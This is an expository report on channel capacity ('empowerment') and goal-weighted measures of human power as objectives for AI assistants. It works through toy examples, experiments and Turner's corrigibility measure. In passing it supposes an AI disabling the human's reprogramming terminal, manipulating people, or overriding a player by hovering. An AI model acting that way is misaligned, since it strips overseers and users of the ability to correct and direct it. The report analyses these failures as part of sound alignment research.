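# Channel Capacity and Goal-Weighted Measures of Human Power

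## What is being measured, and why would an assistant be told to increase it?

A measure of human power is a formula that takes a description of someone's situation and returns a number for how much that person can affect what happens next. Artificial intelligence researchers want such a formula mostly so that they can build an AI assistant that keeps or increases the power of the person it serves, called the principal. There are two competing families of formula. Channel capacity, a quantity from information theory that most of the papers call "empowerment", measures in bits how many distinguishable outcomes a person's actions could bring about, regardless of what anyone wants. Goal-weighted measures calculate how well the person could achieve goals they might have.

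An assistant told to increase its principal's power doesn't have to start by guessing what the principal wants, as most designs for a helpful assistant do. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to the far end, but that helps only if they were going there. Clearing the objects so the person can walk helps under almost any guess about the destination. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, had already suggested that a robot should maintain the channel capacity of the people near it, as a workable stand-in for Isaac Asimov's fictional rule against harming humans. The principal's power can include power over the assistant itself. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, would give the AI only one goal, the principal's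 ability to guide, correct and control it.

### Why not find out what people want?

One reason is that behaviour is a poor guide to goals. Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard technique for inferring goals from behaviour, tries to recover the reward function (a rule that scores outcomes) behind someone's actions. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this problem ill-posed because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Someone who orders soup every day may love soup, or may not have seen the rest of the menu. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates a further difficulty, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018. Behaviour depends on both people's goals and how well they pursue them, so an observer who lacks a correct account of how well they do so can explain the same behaviour with many different goals. Preferring simple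 explanations does not generally identify the true one.

People's goals may also change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, and included the same six pairs twice in every session. The 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions changed their answer to a repeated pair around 6–20% of the time on average, and more often for the difficult pairs. The sessions spanned at most two weeks, a short time for values to change, and the researchers attributed some of the instability to factors like attention and time of day. The study is therefore better evidence that preferences are hard to determine than that they change over time. In either case, an assistant that leaves the decision with the person does not have to decide which of two conflicting answers reflects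 what the person really wants.

Du and colleagues tested the effect of wrong goal inference in a small grid world, with a simulated person at the centre, heavy blocks on all four sides, and an assistant that could move the blocks. When the assistant inferred the goal from a list of two candidates that included the true one, the person always reached it. The success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. The failures happened because the assistant moved a block onto the goal, and the person then stood beside it and gave no further clues. An assistant that raised the person's channel capacity succeeded every time, though successful runs took 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 for inference from the correct short list. The simulated human was very simple, but the comparison is still fair, and it also suggests that an assistant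 with a short, correct list of what someone might want should use it.

Power might be a good substitute for goals the assistant doesn't know because it is useful for many different goals. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) opens with the question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes, even with no particular bottle in mind, because it is good to be prepared. Jacob Cannell makes about the strongest version of this argument in the forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He argues that health, wealth and influence serve nearly any long-term aim, so a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us".

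Salge and colleagues themselves point out that a system that maximises options will not seek out a state that offers few of them, even if somebody wants to reach it. For example, a sleeping person can do very little, so an assistant that steers people towards situations with many options will steer them away from going to bed.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) proposes an assistant that forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals. The assistant still needs a model of how a person would behave if they had a given goal, and a model of how the world responds. Heitzig and Potham call it a "working hypothesis" that such an assistant would be useful as well as safe.

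In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to help programmers by writing the predictable stretch of a program and stopping where the next step became hard to predict. They reasoned that this is where the human has a decision to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. This is somewhat encouraging, since people seem to like an assistant that hands back control at the right moment. But the training rule scored the predictability of text, so the result is little evidence about which formula for power is right.

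### Why the formula matters so much

An assistant of this kind picks whichever action raises its number most, so any gap between the number and the idea behind it affects what the assistant does. Du and colleagues give an example with four doors that a robot can open for someone. Door A is too small for the person to fit through. Doors B and C lead to different places, and door D leads to the same place as C. If the robot's number is the count of open doors, it opens all four. If the number is the count of different places the person can get to, the robot opens B and C and has no reason to open A or D. Both numbers could casually be called "the person's options", though neither depends on where the person wants to go.

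A measure of power can be useful even if no system is told to maximise it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) suggests using one to recognise an AI system that is amassing power, and to track how much power people retain as they hand over control in many small steps. A rough measure might be enough for those purposes. If a capable system were told to maximise the measure, it would need to remain accurate while the system deliberately tried to raise it. The paper does not claim that any of the measures it compares is safe to maximise by itself.

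### States, actions and rewards

Nearly all the formulas share one picture of the world, the Markov decision process. Time moves in steps, and the present situation contains everything that bears on what comes next. A state, *s*, is a full description of the situation at one moment. An action, *a*, is what the person does in that step; write *b* for what the assistant does. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state *s′*:

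P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, *b*)

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. The person's policy, π(*a* | *s*), gives the probability of each action in each state. When behaviour depends on a goal *g*, the policy becomes π(*a* | *s*, *g*), and this dependence will matter a good deal. Once the assistant's policy is fixed, averaging over its action *b* gives P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), the probability that the person's action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, given how the assistant behaves.

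To say how well things go for someone, the theory uses a reward function R(*s*), a number for how good each state is. (Some measures score whole outcomes instead, with a value function *v* that gives each outcome a number.) Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks a reward *t* steps away to γ^*t* of its size, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps off counts for about a third. The value of a state under a policy is the average discounted total, starting from *s*₀ = *s*:

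V(*s*, π) = E[R(*s*₀) + γR(*s*₁) + γ²R(*s*₂) + …]

Here E means the average over everything left to chance. The optimal value is the same quantity under the best possible policy:

V⋆(*s*) = max over π of V(*s*, π)

It describes what a perfect player could get from that position, which real people seldom achieve. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that "value" in this branch of computer science means an estimate of future reward, while in discussions of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) it means a moral or ethical principle.

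### Bits and channels

Channel capacity needs no rewards. It rests on entropy, which is uncertainty in bits about something nobody has looked at yet:

H(X) = −Σ p(*x*) log₂ p(*x*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47, and a coin with two heads has none. Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one thing that comes from learning another:

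I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The last term is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. If a fair coin flip decides whether someone presses a doorbell, and the bell rings exactly when it is pressed, the press and the ring share 1 bit. If faulty wiring makes the bell ring half the time whether or not anyone presses it, the ring is just as uncertain as before, but the press and the ring share 0 bits, so variation in an outcome is not evidence that someone influenced it.

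A communication channel is anything that takes an input *x* and produces an output *y* with known probabilities:

p(*y* | *x*)

Salge and Polani treat a person's surroundings as a communication channel, of which the telephone line is the classic example, with actions as inputs and later states as outputs. For a fixed present state *s*, the transition probabilities P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) define the channel. How much information it carries depends on which actions the person takes and how often; its capacity is the most it could carry under any pattern of actions. Salge and colleagues caution that the link must be causal. Umbrellas and wet streets share information because they tend to occur together, but opening an umbrella does not make a street wet. Finding an action's influence requires asking what would follow if somebody intervened and set it.

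### Two panels

This report uses one small example for every measure. A person sits in front of two panels of buttons and will press one button, once. The meal panel has 4 buttons, one for each of four meals. The light panel has 1,024 buttons, one for each pattern that a row of ten lights can show. The lights are in a locked room where nobody will ever see them, and they affect nothing.

The assistant has a single cable and can connect only one panel, which then works without error. If it connects the meal panel, the press decides dinner and the hidden board keeps the pattern it already had. If it connects the light panel, the press sets the board and the kitchen serves a meal chosen beforehand. In the notation above, *b* is the choice of which panel to connect, *a* is the button, and the state after the press is a meal together with a pattern of lights. The person's goal *g* is one of the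 four meals, but the assistant doesn't know which.

The example is useful because the right answer is clear. Almost anyone would want the meal panel connected, so a formula that scores another option higher has something wrong with it. The example is a simplified variant of a case from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, in which a robot either lets a person's goal-directed moves take effect or gives them a board of switches that is irrelevant to all of their goals.

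In a variant, the person presses a button at random, with each equally likely, so the policy π(*a* | *s*, *g*) is the same for every *g*. With the meal panel connected, dinner still depends entirely on the press, but no longer on what the person would like to eat.

### Two tests

*Does the measure reward the assistant for making trivial choices matter?* A choice is trivial if its outcomes differ in nothing the person could plausibly care about. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, people care whether a room is clean, but not where each dust particle is. With the panels, the test is whether the assistant gains anything by connecting the lights and, above all, whether it gains more than it would by connecting the meals. A little credit for the lights might be harmless, since the assistant would pursue it only when it had nothing better to do. But if the lights score higher than the meals, the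 person loses the choice of dinner. What a person could plausibly care about is a matter of judgement, since a lighting designer might want a say over the lights even in a locked room. A formula can include that judgement only if it contains goals, and someone has to supply it.

*Does the measure reward the assistant for making random choices matter?* A random choice is an action that does not depend on what the person values, such as a twitch or an arbitrary key press. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the information that actions carry into later events, beyond what the person's goal explains, "goal-blind influence". An assistant that tried to increase it might make a person's blinks determine what dinner is ordered. On the panels, the test compares the person pressing buttons with closed eyes to one who presses the button for the meal they want. A measure does badly if random pressing earns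 the assistant as much reward or more.

A measure that scores what a person *could* do, and ignores what they actually do, gives the same number whether the person's eyes are open or closed, because the panel has not changed. That seems right if the person could open their eyes at any moment, but wrong if the closed eyes stand for unlabeled buttons. A person who cannot tell which button brings which meal has no real say over dinner, however well the panel works.

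## What does channel capacity count when it is applied to a person?

Roughly, it counts how many different futures the person could bring about, with a deduction for unreliability. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined it for anything that can sense and act, whether an animal, a robot or a person. Let *A* be a sequence of *n* actions and *S*ₙ what the agent's sensors register once the sequence is over. Their measure is the capacity of the channel from one to the other:

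C(*s*) = max over p(*a*) of I(*A*; *S*ₙ | *S*₀ = *s*)

Here p(*a*) gives a probability to every possible sequence of actions, and the maximum ranges over all such distributions.

A panel with three buttons shows the effect of taking the maximum. The first button always brings soup, the second always brings curry, and the third brings either with equal probability. If someone presses all three equally often, the button they press and the dinner they get share 0.67 bits of information. If they split their presses evenly between the first two, the figure is 1 bit, the highest possible. The capacity is therefore 1 bit, even if the person only ever presses the third button. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the maximising distribution "a device for scoring the state", as opposed to a model of what the human will do.

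### Counting outcomes and subtracting noise

With actions as the input and outcomes as the output, the mutual information is:

I(*A*; *S*ₙ) = H(*S*ₙ) − H(*S*ₙ | *A*)

Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, reads the first term as the variety of outcomes and the second as the part of that variety the agent doesn't control. In a deterministic world each action has exactly one result, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all the outcomes are equally likely, and a person can always make them so by picking one action for each outcome and choosing among those actions at random. With *N* distinguishable outcomes, this gives

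C = log₂ *N*

When channel capacity is applied to a person, two buttons that bring the same meal count as one option. Klyubin and colleagues give the extreme case of an agent that has no control at all because its hundred actions all lead to the same perceived result.

The meal panel has 4 outcomes, so its capacity is 2 bits, while the light panel has 1,024 outcomes and a capacity of 10 bits. An assistant that maximises capacity therefore connects the light panel and leaves the choice of dinner to the kitchen. A panel that could set eleven lights would have a capacity of 11 bits, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the capacity of a similar board of switches can exceed that of the useful option by any amount.

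Now suppose that five of the ten lights flicker at random whatever the person presses. The board can still show all 1,024 patterns, but 5 of its 10 bits are noise, so the capacity falls to 5 bits. Capacity has an advantage here over counting possible states, which would include the random flicker in the person's power.

The deduction can be large. Suppose that half the time the kitchen ignores the order and serves one of the four meals at random. The person still gets the meal they ordered five times out of eight, but the capacity drops from 2 bits to 0.45 bits. Capacity is therefore a poor guide to how often people get what they ask for.

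### How far ahead, and seen by whom?

Anyone who uses the formula has to choose *n*, the number of steps, and decide what counts as the outcome. Both choices can change the answer a lot.

Klyubin and colleagues computed capacity for an agent on an endless square grid that can move one cell in four directions or stay put. In *n* steps it can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells, which gives 2.32 bits for one step, 3.70 for two and 5.93 for five. In a ten-by-ten maze, cells scored between 1 and 2.32 bits for one step, and between 4.50 and 6.41 bits for ten steps, or about 23 to 85 reachable cells. Given enough steps, the agent could reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every starting point would score 6.64 bits and the measure could no longer be used to distinguish good positions from bad ones.

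Whether a person looks powerless can depend on the horizon. A sleeper has almost no capacity over the next five minutes, but about as much as anyone else over the next twenty-four hours. Capacity also depends on whether the outcome is the final state or the whole sequence of states. If the person at the meal panel orders on three successive nights, the final state contains only the last dinner, so the capacity is still 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count the whole sequence, which would give 6 bits for the 64 possible runs of dinners. They also let each action depend on what has happened so far, whereas the 2005 definition fixes the sequence of actions in advance.

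The choice of sensors matters at least as much. Klyubin and colleagues added a box to the grid and measured the agent's capacity over five steps. A nearby box that the agent could not move lowered its capacity slightly, to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box blocked some paths. A box that the agent could push raised the capacity to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent's moves could now also change where the box ended up. When the agent could not sense the box's position, the pushable box made no difference, and the capacity was 5.93 bits everywhere.

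The light panel's score depends on where the channel ends. In the original definition it ends at the person's own senses, and because the person never sees the lights, the light panel scores 0 bits, less than the meal panel. Work on assistants usually ends the channel at the full state of the world, which gives the figure of 10 bits. Going back to the person's senses would not solve the problem. If the locked room had a window, the light panel would score 10 bits again, though the person would care no more about the patterns than before. People also care about things they will never perceive, like whether a donation reached the village it was meant for.

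A designer can also choose by hand which parts of the future count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines a "sensor" as a filter that selects the components of the future state that the agent seeks to control. A filter that kept dinner and dropped the lights would give the right answer here, but only because the designer had already judged what matters.

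### Why the inventors left goals out

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general rule for how an organism or robot should behave, and they objected that engineers had to design a new utility function for every system and task. They noticed that having more options is useful in quite different situations. A high-status chimpanzee has more choice of mates, a person with money can do more things, and a player of the board game Othello does well to keep many moves available. Their rule for an agent with nothing more specific to go on was "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

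Salge and colleagues also argue that natural selection gives an animal very little feedback during its life, so the animal needs stand-ins for survival that it can act on immediately. Pain is one, because it makes a burned animal move away from the fire without having to work out its chances of reproducing. Capacity might be another, since an agent can estimate it from its immediate surroundings, and the formula stays the same if the agent grows a new limb or changes its task. Death reduces capacity to zero, so an agent that maximises capacity will avoid dying.

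This is reasonable for an agent that is choosing its own actions and has no other purpose. But an assistant applies the rule to someone else, who usually does have a purpose, so everything else is not equal. The meal panel and the light panel differ in how much they matter to that person's purpose, which the rule leaves out.

### Human capacity in place of robot laws

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani extended the measure to robots that work near people. They objected that Asimov's laws rely on words like "harm", whose meaning even lawyers dispute and which a robot cannot reliably interpret. Calculating a channel capacity requires only a model of which actions lead to which sensor readings.

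Salge and Polani proposed several capacities in place of Asimov's several laws. The robot maintains the person's capacity and preserves itself by maintaining its own. For obedience, they used a channel from the human's actions to the robot's states, so that what the person does affects what the robot does. Their evidence was a set of proof-of-principle scenarios. They did not offer the scheme as a complete account of ethical behaviour, and they treated safety and compliance as secondary to the robot's main job. One use they had in mind was breaking ties between actions that do that job equally well. This use is much closer to the original "everything else being equal" than an assistant that pursues only human capacity.

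### Du and colleagues: the spread of end states

Du and colleagues kept the idea of a main job, and added human capacity to the robot's ordinary reward:

R = R_original + *c* × (the person's capacity)

The coefficient *c* sets the weight of the second term. In their small grid world, they estimated capacity by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. That is too slow for a robot that learns while a person is using it, and counting distinct states makes little sense when positions vary continuously. So they built a faster proxy that simulates some random actions from the current state and measures the variance of the end states.

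Variance is a rough substitute for channel capacity. Two equally likely landing spots ten metres apart have a variance of 25 square metres and a capacity of 1 bit, while eleven spots spaced evenly over the same ten metres have a lower variance, 10, but a higher capacity, 3.46 bits. Variance also does not subtract noise, and Du and colleagues note that using it assumes noise is the same everywhere. In the grid world, it still worked nearly as well as estimating capacity directly. When the simulated person was trapped in a corner, variance succeeded in 99% of runs and direct estimation in 100%, though the person needed an average of 8.79 steps with variance and 5.24 with direct estimation.

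The more interesting test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. An AI copilot could change the player's inputs but was not given the flags' location. Twenty people practised for 25 rounds, then played 50 rounds with a copilot trained only on landing success and 50 with one that also received the variance bonus. They landed 17% of the time with the first copilot and 33% with the second. They also agreed more strongly that the second made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They rated their own control higher with the second copilot too (4.7 against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

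Doubling the success rate of real people at a difficult task is a good result. It came from making the craft steadier and slower, but the player lost some left and right thrust. When Du and colleagues set *c* too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, and the craft never landed. The proxy may partly explain this, because it measures how varied the lander's next positions could be under random thrusts and doesn't separate the player's thrusts from the copilot's. A hovering craft can still go anywhere, so it scores well even if the player no longer decides where it goes.

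### What the person could do and what they do

Capacity describes the best the person's actions could do as a signal. Realised information uses the same mutual information but drops the maximum, and takes the probabilities of the actions from the person's actual policy π:

I_π(*A*; *S*′ | *s*)

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "on-policy empowerment". It cannot exceed the capacity, because the capacity is the maximum over a set of behaviour patterns that includes the person's real behaviour.

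The information a person realises can be far below the channel's capacity. The meal panel has a capacity of 2 bits for everyone. Someone who wants soup every night and always orders it realises 0 bits, because an observer who knows their habits learns nothing from seeing which button they press. Someone who has soup half the time, curry a quarter of the time and each of the other two meals an eighth of the time realises 1.75 bits. Someone who closes their eyes and presses a button at random realises the full 2 bits, though their choice has nothing to do with the food. Realised information therefore doesn't measure how well people get the meals they want.

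"Actual policy" could mean one person's policy or a whole group's. If the assistant serves many people who each have a firm favourite, and the four favourites are equally common, the group's presses carry 2 bits even though each person is perfectly predictable. An assistant that doesn't know whom it is serving might use the group's figure, and then decisive people would score as high as random ones.

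### Myers and colleagues: learning from actual behaviour

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, built an assistant around realised information, which they call "effective empowerment". Their reason was largely practical. An assistant can record what people do, but it has no recordings of the hypothetical behaviour that would achieve capacity. The objective adds up the information over time:

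E[Σ γ^*t* I(*a*ₜ; *s*⁺ | *s*ₜ)]

Here *a*ₜ is the human's action at step *t*, and *s*⁺ is the state a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely.

They estimate this with contrastive learning, which trains a neural network to tell true pairs from false ones. The network receives a moment from the recordings together with a state that really followed it, plus states that followed other moments, and learns to give the true pair a higher score. One version of the score uses the human's action and another leaves it out. The difference between them approximates, up to a constant:

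log [P(*s*⁺ | *s*, *a*) / P(*s*⁺ | *s*)]

The assistant's reward is positive when the human's action made what followed more likely than it would otherwise have been. Suppose someone chooses each of four meals a quarter of the time, presses the curry button and gets curry. The press raises the probability of curry from ¼ to 1, so the reward is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If they always order curry, the reward is zero because curry was already certain.

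Myers and colleagues first tried the method on the grid with movable blocks. With two blocks it eventually did as well as the variance proxy, though it learned more slowly. With five or more, it earned clearly higher rewards, and the proxy did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They then moved to Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate human players stood in for the human. The scores were:

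| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the reward | Variance proxy | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The variance proxy did worse than random moves in every kitchen. This is fairly strong evidence that the proxy doesn't carry over from simple worlds to complicated ones, but much weaker evidence against capacity itself. The comparison changed both the quantity and the way of estimating it, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from looking at actual behaviour. The experiments also involved no real people.

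The paper proves a link between effective empowerment and the person's average reward, under strong assumptions about which goals people have, and it describes how the objective could go wrong. For example, a family that has a child will have fewer places to go on holiday, but nobody wants an assistant to discourage them from having one for that reason. It also matters whose power the assistant increases. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, found that assistants trained to raise one simulated user's effective empowerment lowered a bystander's in 27–56% of randomly generated grid worlds, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants that inferred the user's goal lowered the bystander's in 49–96%.

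### Ellis and colleagues: writing the predictable part

A program under construction is a state too, and the next piece of text that the programmer types is an action. Ellis and colleagues used this to bring effective empowerment to language models. The information that the next piece of text carries about the finished program cannot exceed the uncertainty about that piece of text:

I(next text; later text) ≤ H(next text)

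Typing code that anyone could predict gives the programmer almost no influence, so the assistant may as well write it. To find such stretches, Ellis and colleagues cut existing programs off at a random point and used a language model to estimate how probable the real continuation was. They kept the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold, and trained the assistant to write that much and stop.

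They tested it first with a simulated programmer, itself a language model, on 554 competition problems. With a small Llama model as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems, against 7.0% for the best of the alternative assistants built on the same model. When a different, larger model played the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. The larger model accepted more suggestions from an untrained assistant limited to ten tokens (word fragments), 54% against 32%, but solved only 15.6% of the problems with it. People may also readily accept suggestions that don't help them much.

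The study with 18 real programmers compared the trained assistant with an untrained one limited to twenty tokens, and most participants preferred the trained one. They accepted few suggestions from either, 8.08% from the trained assistant and 6.18% from the untrained one. For each suggestion they accepted, they later deleted 9.56 characters with the trained assistant and 12.91 with the untrained one. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and they were about half as long. Participants may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less, and the study can't separate that from the value of being left to make the important decisions.

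Although predictable text carries little information, text can be hard to predict without involving a decision that anyone cares about. For example, it is hard to guess whether a programmer will call a variable "total" or "result", and the name stays in the program, so the choice counts in full as influence over the later text. An assistant trained this way would stop and wait for the human to choose the name. In a text editor this takes a second or two, which is probably why the method does well despite the flaw.

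### Capacity to change the AI itself

The outcome at the far end of the channel can also be the AI's own behaviour. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in the 2021 forum post *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*. Corrigibility is an AI's openness to correction by people. Turner measures one aspect of it as

max over p(π_H) of I(π_H; π_AI at time *n*)

given the present state and the AI's present policy. Mathematically this is a channel capacity like the one Klyubin and colleagues defined, and Turner took the idea from their line of work. The input is now the human's whole policy instead of a sequence of actions, and the output is the policy that the AI follows later on. If everything is deterministic, the measure is the logarithm of the number of different AI policies that the human could bring about. A robot that copies a person's every jump scores nothing for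 it, because the jumps don't change the rule it follows.

The maximum covers only human policies that are "cognitively accessible", meaning ones that a person could think of and carry out. This is a useful change from the original, which allows any behaviour. It also lets Turner describe manipulation. In one example, a human and an AI are deciding whether to paint a room red or blue, and the human can reprogram the AI at a terminal. If the AI disables the terminal straight away, the measure falls to its minimum. Manipulating the person also lowers the measure, to the extent that the person makes the same choice whatever they wanted. Honest persuasion does not lower it, since the person could still ignore it.

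Turner presents the post as a way to quantify something, not as a solution, and considers the measure "definitely not safe for a smart AI to optimize against". An AI could score well by reliably doing the opposite of whatever the human asks, or by letting people change its behaviour in ways that affect no decision. One reader of the post gave an example in which an AI has 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. A person who can install any of the good policies has about 100 bits of influence, compared with about 166 for someone who can install only the bad ones. The reader suggested weighting each possible change by how much people would want it, which would put goals back into the formula.

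## Why can capacity favour choices that matter to nobody?

Most of the differences a person could make to the world don't matter to them, but capacity counts those differences in the same bits as the ones that do. On the two panels, a choice among four dinners is worth 2 bits, the same as control over two hidden lights. An assistant with two cables would do no harm, because it would connect both panels for a total of 12 bits. With only one cable, it would connect the light panel instead of the dinner panel whenever the light panel controlled three or more lights. Real assistants have limited time and money, so they will often have to choose between options in this way.

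### A board of switches

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that capacity can be higher for the useless option by any margin. In their setting, a person stands in a hub with *N* rooms leading off it and wants to get into one of them. Once inside a room, they stay there. The hub also has a board of *m* on-off switches that are irrelevant to all of the person's goals. At each of *T* steps, the person can try a door, flip one switch or wait.

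The robot can either let the doors open and disable the switches, or let the switches work and keep the doors shut. Nothing happens at random, so the capacity is log₂ of the number of different histories the person could produce.

With the board connected, each step has *m* + 1 possible results, because either one of the switches flips or nothing changes. (Trying a door now has the same effect as waiting.) Over *T* steps that makes (*m* + 1)^*T* histories, so

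C_board = *T* log₂(*m* + 1)

With the doors working, a history is settled by which room the person enters and when. There are *NT* combinations, plus the history in which they never enter a room:

C_doors = log₂(*NT* + 1)

With 4 rooms, 7 switches and 3 steps, the board allows 8³ = 512 histories, or 9 bits, while the doors allow 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximises capacity therefore connects the board, and the person can't get into any room. If the robot had chosen the doors, the person would have reached whichever room they wanted on the first step. The person could use the switches to signal which of the four rooms they want, which takes only 2 of the 9 bits, but the doors would stay shut.

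The board always wins if it has at least *N* + 1 switches, however many steps there are. This follows from Bernoulli's inequality, (1 + *x*)^*T* ≥ 1 + *Tx*. Setting *x* = *N* + 1 gives

(*m* + 1)^*T* ≥ (*N* + 2)^*T* ≥ 1 + *T*(*N* + 1) > *NT* + 1

So with four rooms, five switches are enough at any horizon. With three steps, two are enough, since they allow 27 histories compared with 13.

The board's capacity can exceed the doors' by any amount. Adding switches raises the board's capacity without changing the doors'. Adding steps raises both, but the board's capacity grows in proportion to *T*, while the doors' grows only with the logarithm of *T*. After 100 steps, the board in the example has a capacity of 300 bits and the doors 8.65.

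Some of that gap arises because entering a room ends the person's choices, whereas they can go on flipping switches forever. If they could walk from any room to any other at each step, three steps would allow 85 histories, or 6.41 bits, still short of the board's 9. Counting only the final state, as the original definition of capacity does, gives 6 bits for the board and 2.32 for the doors. On that count, the seven switches can never give more than 7 bits, however long the person has, but a bigger board can still exceed the doors by any margin.

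The theorem shows that such environments exist, not how common they are. But its condition is not demanding, because people's goals are few and coarse compared with the number of states the world can be in. Someone with enough time can put 20 books on a shelf in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, which is 61 bits, while a free choice among a million careers is only 20 bits.

### Pressing buttons at random

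Arbitrary actions also count fully towards capacity. To reach 2 bits on the meal panel, someone has to press all four buttons equally often, which nobody with a favourite meal would do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call the behaviour that achieves capacity a "randomisation device". Someone who presses with closed eyes comes closer to this behaviour than someone who knows what they want, but the assistant's score is the same for both.

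Capacity excludes noise in the world, but not randomness in how the person chooses. Suppose the kitchen rolls a four-sided die to decide what to serve. The person has no influence over dinner, so the capacity is 0 bits. If the person instead rolls the die and presses the button it indicates, the capacity and the realised information are both 2 bits, even though dinner is just as random as before.

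One could reply that the person was free to ignore the die, and that a measure of power should count what people could do. That is a good reply if they really could have done it. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell points out that anyone could gain control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency today by typing certain fairly short strings of characters. Capacity counts that money as already theirs, because the formula doesn't require them to know what to type. Cannell suggests counting only the outcomes that an agent could realistically reach with its limited computation. Heitzig and Potham similarly criticise capacity for not accounting for bounded rationality. Such a correction would fix the cryptocurrency case but not the case of the lights, because anyone can press a button.

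A reader of Cannell's post gave a more extreme example. An AI could put a person in front of a box that encrypts everything they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Encryption loses no information, so the person's capacity would be enormous. But they would have no idea what any of their actions did, and would be very unlikely to produce a universe they liked.

Realised information depends on what people actually do, so one might expect it to handle arbitrary behaviour better. In one respect it does worse. For a single press, with *G* standing for the person's goal, it splits into two parts:

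I(*A*; *S*′) = I(*G*; *S*′) + I(*A*; *S*′ | *G*)

The part I(*G*; *S*′) is how much the outcome depends on what the person wanted. The rest is the goal-blind influence, which comes from randomness in how they act. Here are the figures for the meal panel when each of the four meals is equally likely to be the one the person wants:

| How the person presses | Total (bits) | Explained by the goal | Goal-blind |
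|---|---|---|---|
| Always the meal they want | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| At random half the time | 2 | 0.45 | 1.55 |
| Always at random | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The total is the same whether or not people can act on their goals, so rewarding an assistant for it gives the assistant no reason to help them do so. If the assistant serves one person who always wants soup, the goal never varies and so explains none of the variation in that person's choices. The score then comes entirely from the goal-blind column, which rises as the person's behaviour becomes more random. The assistant could therefore raise its score by removing the labels from the buttons, so that the person has to press them at random.

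Realised information can handle trivial choices better than capacity does. In the example with the rooms, people who want to enter a room try the doors and leave the switches alone. Their actions carry 0 bits when the board is connected and 2 bits when the doors work, so the robot would choose the doors. This works only if people ignore things that don't matter to them. If they have to choose anyway, they will probably choose arbitrarily because nothing is at stake.

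In the standard model of imperfect human choice, a person can realise more bits on choices that don't matter to them than on choices that do. A Boltzmann-rational person picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(*β* × value), where a higher *β* means more reliable choices. Suppose soup is worth 1, the other meals are worth 0 and *β* is 5. On the meal panel, the person presses the soup button 98% of the time and realises 0.17 bits. On the light panel, every pattern is worth the same to them, so they press all 1,024 buttons equally often and realise 10 bits.

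*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses this same model of people in its proof that effective empowerment is linked to reward. For sufficiently long horizons, the result is

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (*β*/e) × average reward

The average here covers many possible reward functions, which the proof assumes are spread uniformly over all the states of the world. A typical person drawn from that distribution would care about the exact pattern of the lights as much as about what they ate. The light panel isn't trivial to that person, so the guarantee doesn't contradict the soup example. But nearly everyone cares about dinner and not about the lights, and the guarantee doesn't cover them.

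### Does a long horizon help?

Cannell argues that examples like these cover too short a period, and that over a long enough one, the best plans for almost any set of values start in the same way. He puts this more formally in the comments, where he says that as the discount factor approaches 1, planning for power increasingly leads to the same actions as planning for the person's true values, for a wide class of values. He gives the same answer to the worry that an AI would exploit the gap between the measure and what people want, because there would be little gap to exploit if the plans converged.

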